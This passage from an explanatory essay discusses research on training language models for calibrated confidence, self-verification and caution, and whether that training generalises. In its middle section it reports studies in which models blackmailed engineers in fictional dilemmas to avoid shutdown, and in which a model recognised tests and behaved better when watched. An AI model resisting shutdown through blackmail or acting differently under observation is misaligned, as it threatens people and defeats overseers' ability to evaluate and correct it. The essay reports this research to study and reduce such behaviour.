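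Such errors were not rare in one very small sample. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and had each model give three additional answers to each question. In four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all the additional answers supported the mistake. But the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 against 0.765 and 0.790. Stated confidence can therefore contain information that agreement among a few answers does not, at least on familiar trivia.

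### Learning from agreement without an answer key

Calibration training can also fail to carry over from one subject to another. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used Damani's reward to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.338 to 0.080 on a mathematics competition, but only from 0.873 to 0.730 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

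Their remedy, published in October 2026, adapts a model to new questions without an answer key. The model answers each question 32 times. Training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for stating a confidence equal to the share of attempts that gave the same answer. If 24 of the 32 attempts name 1961, the target confidence for that answer is 75%. After this further training, the model's ECE on Natural Questions was 0.290. Its AUROC rose from 0.658 to 0.863, and its accuracy from 12.6% to 15.0%.

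The method has the weakness that Yax and colleagues identified, because it treats agreement among answers as a sign that they are correct. If all 32 attempts give the same wrong answer, training rewards that answer and sets its confidence target at 100%. Zhang and colleagues warn that training can make this worse, because the targets rise as the model becomes more consistent, and it may end up giving one wrong answer every time with complete confidence. To slow this feedback, they base the targets mostly on answers the model gave before training. This helps prevent new errors of this kind but doesn't correct a misconception the model started with. They also prove that their objective stays close to the ideal one, but only if agreement is on average close to the true chance of being right.

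The results are still useful, because small models tend to give varied answers to obscure questions they can't answer. But an accuracy of 15.0% and an ECE of 0.290 imply an average confidence of up to 44%, so considerable overconfidence remained. This kind of training would strengthen the agent's mistaken belief that deleting a synchronised file removes only the local copy.

### Whether trained conduct carries over

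The experiments so far cover calibration, self-verification and abstention. For consequence-checking, the closest evidence comes from alignment training, where the main question is again whether models apply what they learn beyond their training examples.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the training put the user, not the model, in the difficult position. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

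Training on the reasons for good behaviour seems to generalise better than training on examples of it alone. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, training on responses that included ethical deliberation cut the rate of blackmail from 22% to 3%, while the same responses without the deliberation cut it only to 15%. Clauday also reports that training on 3 million tokens of ethical advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test.

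What a model has already learned also affects what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed.

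A good score after training may only mean that the model has learned to recognise tests. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but had realised when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signal of this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%, according to the review *Balancing Rigor and Utility*.

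### Training or scale in the newest models

These experiments make it more plausible that targeted training, rather than scale, caused much of the improvement in newer models. Training changed the skills substantially while model size stayed the same, and after training, a 3-billion-parameter model was better than much larger ones at declining unanswerable questions. OpenAI's products are consistent with this explanation. GPT-6 Astra was specifically trained in caution before its good workplace results, and GPT-6 Sol's reports became more truthful without a clear gain in cybersecurity skill.

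Evidence that training can improve a skill doesn't establish that it did so in a particular product. The training experiments on calibration, self-verification and abstention used models of at most about 14 billion parameters, mostly on questions with known answers. In larger models, ordinary training may already teach part of what direct training adds, as it apparently did for checking at 7 billion parameters. Scale may also determine how much a model can gain from direct training, since a model can't name a missing fact or foresee a broken backup if it doesn't understand the problem.

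If targeted training is responsible for the improvements, they should be largest in situations that resemble the training. Equal gains in skills that no training addressed would be evidence against this explanation, unless the training had taught a general habit, as the training on ethical advice seems to have done. Astra's large improvement on OpenAI's "access denied" test is hard to interpret because the test is newer than Astra's training. Either the training in caution carried over to the test, or greater capability helped.

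A developer could settle much of this by training a new flagship model twice, once with and once without the data and rewards aimed at these skills. If the version without them were nearly as well calibrated, caught as many of the same planted errors and caused as little damage, there would be little case for targeted training. A cheaper test would give several sizes of one model the same later training. If the larger models did steadily better on a fixed set of errors, that would be evidence that scale improves these skills, especially if the gains extended to errors that the models make confidently and repeat on every attempt.
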